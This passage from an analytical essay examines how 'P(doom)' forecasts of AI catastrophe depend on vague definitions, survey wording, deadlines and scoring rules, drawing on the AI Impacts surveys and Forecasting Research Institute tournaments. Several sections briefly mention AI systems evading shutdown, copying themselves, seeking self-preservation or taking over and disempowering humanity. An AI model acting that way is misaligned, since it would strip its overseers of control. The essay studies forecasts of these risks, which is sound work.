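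### Every way of drawing the line

Another approach keeps truth and falsity as they are and lets the boundary vary. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives a short account of this view, which philosophers call supervaluationism. A vague claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible way of sharpening the word, and indeterminate if it is true on only some of them. Each sharpening $s$ turns doom into a definite event $D_s$ with an ordinary probability, so the answer is a set:

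$$\{P(D_s) : s \text{ is admissible}\}.$$

If the four admissible sharpenings put the cutoff after the first, second, third and fourth rows of the table, the forecaster gets probabilities of 4%, 7%, 20% and 30%, and she reports a range of 4% to 30%. "Doom or not doom" has a probability of 100% on every sharpening, so the contradictions disappear.

Smith's 17.5% is the average of the probabilities of doom on these sharpenings, if the strictest gets a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, and it doesn't match any one of them. Someone could treat those weights as guesses about where the true boundary lies. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson would do so, since they hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, 17.5% could be an ordinary credence. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds it beyond belief that such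 hidden facts exist, even for an old and common word like "rich". They are even harder to believe in for "doom" as AI researchers use it, because that sense is less than twenty years old.

A probability range that comes from vagueness can get wider as people learn more. Williams, in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, imagines a colour patch in a bag that is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. Confidence that the patch is red should be 1 on a sharpening that counts the borderline shade as red, and 0.5 on one that doesn't. Anyone who looked in the bag and saw the borderline shade would go from a range of 0.5–1 to a range of 0–1. Likewise, if the forecaster learnt for certain that comfortable disempowerment was coming, her range for doom would go from 4–30% to 0–100%.

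The main objection to ranges is that they don't tell people what to do. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, presses it against sets of probabilities in general, and Karge (2021) sums up the charge as the lack of any adequate account of how such beliefs show up in decisions. Two bets bring out the problem. One costs 20 dollars and pays 100 if doom happens, which is a bad buy at 4% and a good one at 30%. The other costs 75 dollars and pays 100 if doom doesn't happen, which is a good buy if doom has a 4% chance and a bad one if it has a 30% chance. The range seems to leave the forecaster free to refuse both. Yet anyone who bought both would pay 95 dollars and collect 100, wherever the line fell. (Collecting might be awkward.)

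*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) proposes that a rational agent picks a resolution of the indeterminacy at random and is then bound by it in later decisions. If the forecaster refuses the bet on doom, she commits herself to a resolution on which doom is at most 20% likely. The other bet is then clearly worth taking, so she no longer passes up a sure gain. But her initial choice is still arbitrary. That may be tolerable when one person has 20 dollars at stake, but a regulator who had to stop any project with a P(doom) above 10% would be making that decision arbitrarily too.

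The ends of the range are imprecise too, because "admissible" is itself vague. For example, it is unclear whether any admissible sharpening counts a disaster that kills four billion people and takes three centuries to repair as doom. If one does, the top of the range rises from 30% to 40%. Field adds that explanations of which sharpenings are admissible tend to rely on the idea of a determinate case, which they were supposed to explain.

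### Belief that isn't credence

Stephen Schiffer thinks people are ambivalent about borderline cases, and that ambivalence is a different attitude from uncertainty. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, explains the difference with Schiffer's example of Tom Cruise gradually losing his hair and getting fat. An onlooker might be 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, she should be only 0.36 confident that both are true. But if he is borderline fat and borderline bald, and she is inclined to degree 0.6 to call him each, she can be equally inclined to call him both. Schiffer's rule for this "vagueness-related partial belief" gives a conjunction the lower of its two values instead of multiplying them.

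Most real cases mix the two attitudes. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, sets out Schiffer's basic law for them, in which $S$ is ordinary partial belief and $V$ is the vagueness-related kind:

$$S(p) + S(\neg p) + V(p) + V(\neg p) = 1.$$

The forecaster has an ordinary belief of 4% in doom and 70% in its absence. The remaining 26% is ambivalence, which her degrees of truth divide into 13.5% for doom and 12.5% against. Adding the 4% and the 13.5% would give Smith's number, 17.5%, but that total would not distinguish someone who fears extinction from someone who expects comfortable disempowerment.

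But Schiffer's rules have problems. MacFarlane shows that if Tek is taller than Tim and both are borderline tall, the rules can make a person believe "Tim is tall and Tek isn't" exactly as strongly as "both are tall". He also uses Schiffer's own methods to construct a case in which the four quantities add up to 0.97. Wright objects to the larger project of using this attitude to explain what vagueness is. If the concept "bald" produces the ambivalence, the concept was already vague. If it doesn't, a neurological disorder could produce the same attitude towards snow tomorrow without making snow tomorrow a borderline case.

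Field also gives up the ordinary rules, but in a simpler way. Belief in a claim is the probability that the claim is determinately true:

$$Q(A) = P(\text{determinately } A).$$

This gives 4% for doom and 70% for not doom. The missing 26% is the degree to which the forecaster thinks the question has no determinate answer. "Doom or not doom" still gets 100%. The rationale is that it is misguided to speculate about which way a borderline case "really" goes, so forecasters shouldn't split their belief between the two answers.

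Dietz objects that this amounts to revising probability theory, since a person's beliefs in a claim and in its denial no longer add up to 100%. The rule also does not distinguish among borderline cases. If the forecaster moved all 13 points from comfortable disempowerment to a remnant of survivors, her forecast would be far grimmer, but her belief in doom would stay at 4%. She can partly fix this by also reporting 30%, which is one minus her belief in "not doom". The two figures then match the ends of the supervaluationist range.

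| Account | Doom | Not doom |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's expected truth | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Supervaluationism | 4% to 30% | 70% to 96% |
| Schiffer's two kinds of belief | 4% ordinary, 13.5% vagueness-related | 70% ordinary, 12.5% vagueness-related |
| Field's determinate truth | 4% | 70% |

### When the borderline cases matter

"Heavy rain tomorrow" is also vague, but people accept forecasts of it. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to rain that anyone would call heavy and 2% to rain that people might argue about. The strict answer is 30%, the broad answer is 32%, and Smith's figure lies between them, so the choice of theory can change the answer by at most two points. In the doom forecast it can change the answer by 26 points, because borderline outcomes account for 26 of the 30 points in the broad answer.

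Even a wide range is no problem if every sharpening supports the same decision. A precaution that is justified whenever P(doom) exceeds 2% is justified at both 4% and 30%. Forecasters can also still be compared. If a second forecaster doubles the probability of each of the first four outcomes, her range is 8% to 60%, which overlaps with the original, so the ranges alone don't show who is more pessimistic. But Bradley also describes comparing probabilities one sharpening at a time, and by that method she gives doom twice the probability under every sharpening. The two forecasters therefore have a real disagreement about AI, even though "doom" is vague.

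Vagueness causes the most trouble when a policy makes one outcome less likely and another more likely. Suppose that handing the world's armies to a dependable AI system would cut the probability of extinction from 4% to 1% by preventing wars, but raise the probability of comfortable disempowerment from 13% to 20%. P(doom) would fall from 4% to 1% on the strict reading, but rise from 30% to 34% on the broad one and from 17.5% to 18.7% by Smith's formula. People who agreed on all these probabilities could still argue about whether the policy reduces P(doom), and further research on AI wouldn't settle the argument.

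### Publishing the whole table

The forecaster could avoid choosing a theory by publishing her six probabilities and leaving out the total. Readers could then decide for themselves which outcomes count as doom. This would also help anyone making a decision, because they need the probability of each outcome and a judgement of how good or bad it is, not a classification of it as doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out Christiano's separate figures, with the components of each total underneath. Those figures were a step in this direction, but his events overlap. Outcomes that don't overlap and whose probabilities add up to 100% are easier to use.

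The table's rows also have borderline cases. In one possible future, people keep the legal right to overrule AI systems but never use it and have forgotten how. This could count as either comfortable disempowerment or a good future. If such worlds account for 20 of the 60 percentage points the forecaster gives to a good future, her probability of disempowerment could be either 13% or 33%, and that ambiguity is larger than the one the table was meant to remove. She can add a row for these worlds, which helps because the row describes something people could look for. But she then has to estimate a seventh probability, when she may have had little confidence in the first six.

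A full table is also hard to quote. Journalists will want a total, and if she doesn't give one, they will pick some rows and add them up. She could give them a sentence to print, saying that there is a 4% chance that AI kills everyone and a 30% chance if one includes outcomes that only some people would call doom, with comfortable disempowerment making up half of the difference.

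## How surveys and tournaments define the event, and how much the wording matters

A forecaster who publishes her own number can explain it afterwards, but people who run surveys must choose their wording before anyone answers, and anyone who quotes the result relies on that wording, knowingly or not. Most question writers define the event in one of two ways. Some set a number of deaths or survivors, which nearly passes Howard's clarity test but leaves out cases where humanity is disempowered but lives comfortably. Others ask about extinction together with something like "disempowerment", which covers more of what people fear but leaves each respondent to decide what that term means.

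### Counting survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, took the first approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and wrote out their reasons. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. The institute published its report in July 2023.

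The tournament used two thresholds. AI would have caused a catastrophe if more than 10% of humans died within five years, and extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained. A remnant of 4,000 would therefore count as extinct. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

- By 2100, the superforecasters gave catastrophe 2.13% and extinction 0.38%. The experts gave 12% and 3%.
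- By 2050, the superforecasters gave 0.73% and 0.03%, and the experts 5% and 1.1%.
- By 2030, the superforecasters gave 0.01% and 0.0001%, and the experts 0.35% and 0.02%.

These are beliefs from before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the forecasts closed.

For 2100, raising the threshold from a tenth of humanity to nearly all of it cut the experts' figure to a quarter of its original value and the superforecasters' to less than a fifth. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave 3.99% and 1.9% for similar events, a drop of only about half. The gap was far larger for 2030. The superforecasters thought extinction by then was a hundred times less likely than catastrophe. That makes sense if killing the last few thousand people takes much more capable AI, or much more time, than killing the first few hundred million. How much the definition matters therefore depends on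 the date of the forecast.

Neither threshold covers a world in which AI systems rule permanently and everyone is well fed. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with Ord's 10%, which is 26 times as high. A footnote warns that Ord's definition is strictly broader and his deadline is 2120, so not all of the gap reflects disagreement about AI.

Even the institute's own comparisons can mix a change of wording with a change of belief. After the tournament, it asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for human labour in all areas) had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100. The same people's median in the tournament was 0.225%, and Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their forecasts. However, the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the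 later one, as she quotes it, was about "human extinction" and did not specify a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from any cause was also 1%. If they took the later question literally, the assumption may not have changed their forecasts at all. Most of them probably took it for granted that the question was about AI, but there is no way to confirm that from the numbers.

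### Naming a cause, adding a deadline

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, took the second approach. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15% of those it reached. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the results. They gave each respondent, at random, one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

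- With "future AI advances" as the cause, 1,321 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
- With "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, 661 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.
- With "future AI advances" as the cause and a limit of 100 years, 655 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

Respondents gave the more specific outcome a higher probability, which is inconsistent. Losing control of AI systems is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. The same thing happened in the group's 2022 survey, where the medians were the same as in 2023 and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. No individual respondent was inconsistent, because nobody saw both questions. But random assignment should have made the groups alike. With groups this large, chance alone would typically separate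 the two 2023 means by little more than a percentage point, and they differ by 3.2 points. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

The 100-year limit, by contrast, had little effect on the answers. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers may have expected nearly all of the danger to fall within a century, or those asked about "future AI advances" may already have had something like a century in mind.

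Nearly all the respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact, from very good to very bad. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. These answers are surprisingly low. The category is at least as broad as extinction, and respondents were assuming that very powerful AI exists, so their answers should be at least as high as those for extinction alone. Instead, the mean was little more than half of the 16.2% that people gave when they considered extinction by itself, probably because they now had to divide the 100% between good and bad outcomes.

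Grace and colleagues infer from the similar medians on all four questions that people who put probability on "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind. That may be right, but the share of researchers who gave at least 10% still ranged from 38% on the fourth question to 51% on the question about control. Whether "half of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of disaster in 2023 therefore depends on which question one quotes.

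The format of a question can matter even more than its content. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. The same researchers cite a study in which college graduates, asked in different formats about existential risk from AI, gave answers almost six orders of magnitude apart. The low answers came from people who had first seen example odds of other unlikely events. Researchers who work with numbers may be less affected by the format, but AI Impacts didn't test them this way, so its 5% could partly reflect an answer box where whole percentages are the natural thing to enter.

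### Why the mean is three times the median

Because a probability can't go below zero, people who think the risk is large can raise an average much more than people who think it is tiny can lower it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the first question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

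Suppose ten respondents answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, almost exactly the survey's figures, and the two highest answers make up about three quarters of the total. If the highest answer fell from 70% to 20%, the mean would fall to 11.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

So "AI researchers say 5%" and "AI researchers say 16%" are both accurate reports of the same answers. The median, 5%, is the better guide to what a typical researcher believed. The mean, 16%, is the probability you get by giving every respondent's view equal weight, and how far to trust it depends heavily on whether the respondents who gave the highest probabilities had good reasons or were just being emphatic.

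Summaries of the results tend to omit the question's wording as well as the choice of average. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter describes the answer to the question with a time limit as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", and the AI Impacts paper presents all three questions under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Neither the description nor the heading mentions disempowerment. Nobody asked respondents to separate the two outcomes, so a researcher who answered 5% may have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

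### Two camps and a longer horizon

The best evidence on whether people disagree about AI or about definitions comes from a small follow-up to the tournament, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2023, the study brought together eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided the field is as a whole. For eight weeks the two sides read, debated online and had to summarise each other's views on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

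The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either world output stays below a trillion dollars a year or the population stays below a million, for at least a million years. The question has a definite answer in principle, but nobody could confirm such a collapse until the million years had passed. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to events outside the study, such as governments starting to take AI seriously.

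Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a different event, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, still before 2100. The sceptics gave 1% and the concerned group 32%. Their report describes these forecasts as closer together. The ratio between the groups' forecasts did fall, from 167 to 32, but the gap grew from 20 to 31 percentage points. The two groups still disagreed widely, so their dispute was not only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

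The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a longer list of outcomes. The list included extinction through AI's intentions, by accident or through misuse, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the concerned group gave 40%.

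The study doesn't show that the two camps had agreed all along and were only arguing about words, because the period and the outcomes changed together. Nobody knows what the sceptics would have said about low well-being by 2100, or about extinction alone by the year 3000. Timing seems to have mattered a lot, though. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the groups' median answers were 2045 and 2450. That four-century gap is a real disagreement about the world. It leads to different probabilities when a question has a deadline of 2100, but most of it doesn't show up when the question covers a thousand years.

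Participants also tried to resolve their deeper disagreement by looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best question they found for bringing the camps together was whether an independent evaluator would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

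Some people on the worried side thought even this definition missed what they feared. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from an AI takeover. He expects the economy to boom after a takeover and the AI systems to keep some humans around, so neither the output nor the population threshold would be met. Someone with his views who put existential catastrophe, in his sense, at 40% would have had to answer about 10% in the study.

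The institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. After several rounds with experts, it couldn't find satisfactory resolution criteria (the written rules for later judging a question as yes or no) for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. At least one participant's forecast fell during the project because they moved some of their probability from catastrophe to takeover, which didn't count.

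### The same words and different people

People disagree widely even when they answer nearly the same question, which suggests that wording doesn't explain most of the spread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the first AI Impacts question from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, against the researchers' 16.2%, and its median was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The comparison isn't clean, because the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered bands instead of a blank box, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. But people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and that probably accounts for much of the difference.

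Kauk put the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 large language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10% and their mean 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had varied five times as much. The models' agreement doesn't show that the question is clear, since they had learned from much of the same text. They mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, which suggests that some of them were repeating published numbers, perhaps including answers to this question.

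Researchers can also find out why people differ by asking what they believe about AI instead of asking for a probability. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of those contacted, and had them rate their agreement with nine statements. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a tool that people can always switch off and others seeing it as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

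Field's results can't be turned into a P(doom), and they show how an undefined word can obscure what respondents mean. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. These answers are compatible. An expert who thinks the risk is 5% and keeps hearing 50% could agree with both, as could one who takes "catastrophic" to mean a serious accident in the first statement and extinction in the second.

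Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2023 study, in which sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and barely changed their views.

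### Assumptions and smaller disasters

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used essentially the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel had no question about extinction.

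This time the institute specified what respondents should assume about AI. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under slow progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 were thus five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In the tournament, forecasts of catastrophe had exceeded forecasts of extinction by about the same factor.

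The tournament's AI experts had given 12% for 2100 without any assumption about progress. An overall figure from the panel would presumably lie between 2% and 10%, but the institute hasn't published one for this question. Even a figure below 12% might not mean that experts have become a little less worried since 2022, because the panel and the tournament drew on different experts.

The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction but were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster, so which group is more pessimistic about AI depends on the event being forecast.

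Even professional question writers can misread the answers. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after a blogger, titotal, showed that it had made an error about how a question was framed. The question involved predicting other people's judgements.

The table puts the wordings next to the answers. Where it gives two figures, they are in the same order as the groups.

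| Event, caused by AI | Deadline | Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI advances | None | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | None | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances | 100 years | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, if machines outdo workers at every task | None | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 9% |
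| Extinction or severe disempowerment, with "unimpeded" added | None | Harvard event audience | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI advances | None | Language models, 2026 | 10% | 10.2% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Superforecasters; AI experts, 2022 | 0.38%; 3% | – |
| Over 10% of humans dead within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters; AI experts, 2022 | 2.13%; 12% | – |
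| Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | Sceptics; concerned, 2023 | 0.12%; 20% | 0.46%; 23.8% |
| Over 60% of humans dead within five years | 2100 | Sceptics; concerned, 2023 | 1%; 32% | – |
| Extinction, population halved or very low well-being | 1,000 years | Sceptics; concerned, 2023 | 30%; 40% | – |
| Over 10% of humans dead within five years | 2100 | Experts assuming slow progress; rapid progress, 2026 | 2%; 10% | – |
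| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Superforecasters; experts, 2026 | 70%; 62% | – |

### Dividing up the spread

In the tournament, the same two groups gave forecasts for two definitions and three dates, so we can roughly estimate how much each factor matters. The median forecasts for AI ranged from 0.0001% (superforecasters, extinction by 2030) to 12% (experts, catastrophe by 2100), a 120,000-fold difference.

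Changing the date, then the definition, then the group takes the forecast from the lowest figure to the highest, multiplying it by 3,800, 5.6 and 5.6 in turn. In the reverse order, the factors are 200 for the group, 17.5 for the definition and 34 for the date. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms, which count every tenfold increase equally. By that measure, the date accounts for 70% of the spread in the first order and 30% in the second. Neither order is more correct, but averaging over all six possible orders attributes about half of the spread to the date, a quarter to the definition and slightly more than a quarter to the group.

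Much of the date's share comes from 2030, by which almost nobody in the tournament expected extinction. If the range starts instead at the superforecasters' 0.03% for extinction by 2050, the spread shrinks to a factor of 400. The same averaging then attributes about 25% of the spread to the date, 34% to the definition and 41% to the group. These shares describe the medians of one tournament in 2022 and would change with other thresholds or participants. Still, they suggest that for forecasts covering several decades, definitions matter about as much as the difference between experts and superforecasters.

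In the AI Impacts data, however, the choice among the three wordings of the extinction question accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the answers. The means differed by at most five percentage points between wordings, while answers to the same wording had a standard deviation of 22 to 26 points.

Some of that spread may come from different readings of the question rather than disagreement about AI. Every version contained the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and one researcher may have counted living comfortably under AI rule as disempowerment while another didn't. The tournament's results don't settle this, because both of its definitions count deaths. None of these surveys asked the same people for separate probabilities of extinction and disempowerment by the same date, so the data don't show how much of the spread comes from disempowerment, the most disputed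 part of the definition.

Christiano's published numbers and Greenblatt's comment both suggest that someone who counts permanent loss of control, or an irreversibly bad future, may have a P(doom) about four times as high as someone with the same expectations who counts only mass death or collapse. That would explain a large part of the difference between 5% and 20%, but very little of the difference between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. Those two groups shared a definition anyway.

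The group's share is also hard to interpret. It may arise because the groups have different evidence or habits of reasoning, or because people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so short-run track records don't show which group deserves more trust.

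A better survey could ask each person to fill in a table like the invented forecaster's, once for 2050 and once for 2100. This would show how much people still disagree under each definition. The AI Impacts results suggest that people would give lower probabilities for extinction in the table than when asked about it alone, so the survey should ask half the respondents only about extinction, as a check.

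## Whether such a forecast can ever be scored

A stranger has reason to take a superforecaster's 17% seriously because other people have checked many of her earlier forecasts against what happened. To do that, they need a rule that scores a stated probability against the outcome, and the rule must not reward her for stating a probability other than the one she believes.

The best-known rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible mark. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks a bill has a 20% chance of passing. If she says 20%, she will score 0.64 if it passes and 0.04 if it fails, which by her own lights averages 0.16. Saying 0% would average 0.20, and saying 50% would average 0.25. In general, someone with credence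 $p$ who states $q$ expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster can control only $(q-p)^2$, which is zero only when she reports the probability she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

### One planet

If the event is human extinction, a forecast can be scored only if people survive. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the only part of her expected score she could ever receive is $(1-p)q^2$. For any $p < 1$, that is smallest at $q = 0$, so a forecaster who cares about her score should report zero.

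Survival wouldn't tell us much about which forecast was better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and 2036 arrives with everyone alive. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.0001. But the first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the outcome favours the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. It also can't show whether either person is calibrated, which would mean that about a tenth of the things they call 10% likely come true. A statistician using the conventional 5% threshold would need to see 29 independent Earths all survive before rejecting the 10% forecast.

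If one forecaster gave a 99% chance of doom by 2036 and another gave 10%, survival past that date would favour the second by 90 to 1. A high forecast with a deadline can therefore fail badly, but the complaint that no outcome could count against a P(doom) is right about low and middling numbers, and about numbers without a date.

Forecasts about a game can be scored by replaying it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. The researchers can continue from the same saved position many times and count how often each outcome occurs, or change one thing and see what difference it makes.

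### Markets and prepaid bets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A "yes" contract on extinction is worthless if held to the end, because nobody would be alive to collect. Someone certain of doom therefore has no more reason to buy and hold it than someone who thinks doom is impossible. The "no" contract pays out in every future where anyone can spend the money. This biases the "yes" price towards zero, whatever the traders believe. Interest rates distort the price further, since few people want to lock up 97 cents for ten years to gain three. A trader might still buy "yes" hoping to resell it next month to someone more frightened, but that is a bet on how other traders will feel about extinction rather than on whether it will happen.

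A bet on doom can work if the optimist pays first, while the money is still of use to the pessimist. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Caplan (2017) says he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and that Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the central term, given in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth on that date. Yudkowsky would therefore owe the money even if humans were living comfortably under permanent AI rule.

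What does accepting the bet reveal about a person's credence? If he discounts future money at a real rate $r$ a year, he breaks even over thirteen years when his probability of doom is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1+r)^{13}.$$

The bet breaks even for Yudkowsky at a 50% probability of doom if he is indifferent between money now and money later, at about 27% if he discounts future money at 3% a year, and at roughly zero if he discounts it at 5.5%, which makes the bet equivalent to a fair loan. He may well have meant it as a sincere wager, but the terms don't prove that he did.

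Shorter bets reveal more about a bettor's credence. Greg Colbourn, who accepted $250 from Caplan on the same terms, also made a larger bet that ends in 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the other bettor paid €10,000 up front, and Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation from April 2024, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. As a loan, this would cost him about 20% a year above inflation. At a discount rate of 3%, he breaks even if his credence in extinction by then is about 44%. The other bettor put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. However, the €10,000 went to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports, so he could accept with a lower credence if he thinks a donation in 2024 does more good than twice as much in 2028. A prepaid bet also depends on the pessimist's ability and willingness to pay years later.

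### Predicting other forecasters

If the outcome won't be known in time to score a forecast, perhaps it can be scored against other people's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for dates after 2030, rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting people with strong records into independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. The hope is that forecasters can best predict what careful people will conclude by being careful themselves.

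They illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who alone changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects that all who do it will reach the same figure, only 500 million is stable.

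That last assumption is hard to accept for AI. The sceptics and concerned participants who argued for eight weeks in 2023 still finished at 0.12% and 20% respectively. The formal version of the argument also assumes that each person's research gives an unbiased estimate of the truth. If everybody shares a mistake, a forecaster can win the prize by predicting that mistake.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which had answers by the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes under Brier scoring, one competed under reciprocal scoring to match a panel of superforecasters, and one had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, so reciprocal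 scoring did about as well as Brier scoring and clearly better than no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates rather than just the middle one, Brier scoring did better than reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 against −0.51. The experiment is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but little evidence on whether a crowd can be right about something that has never happened, eighty years ahead.

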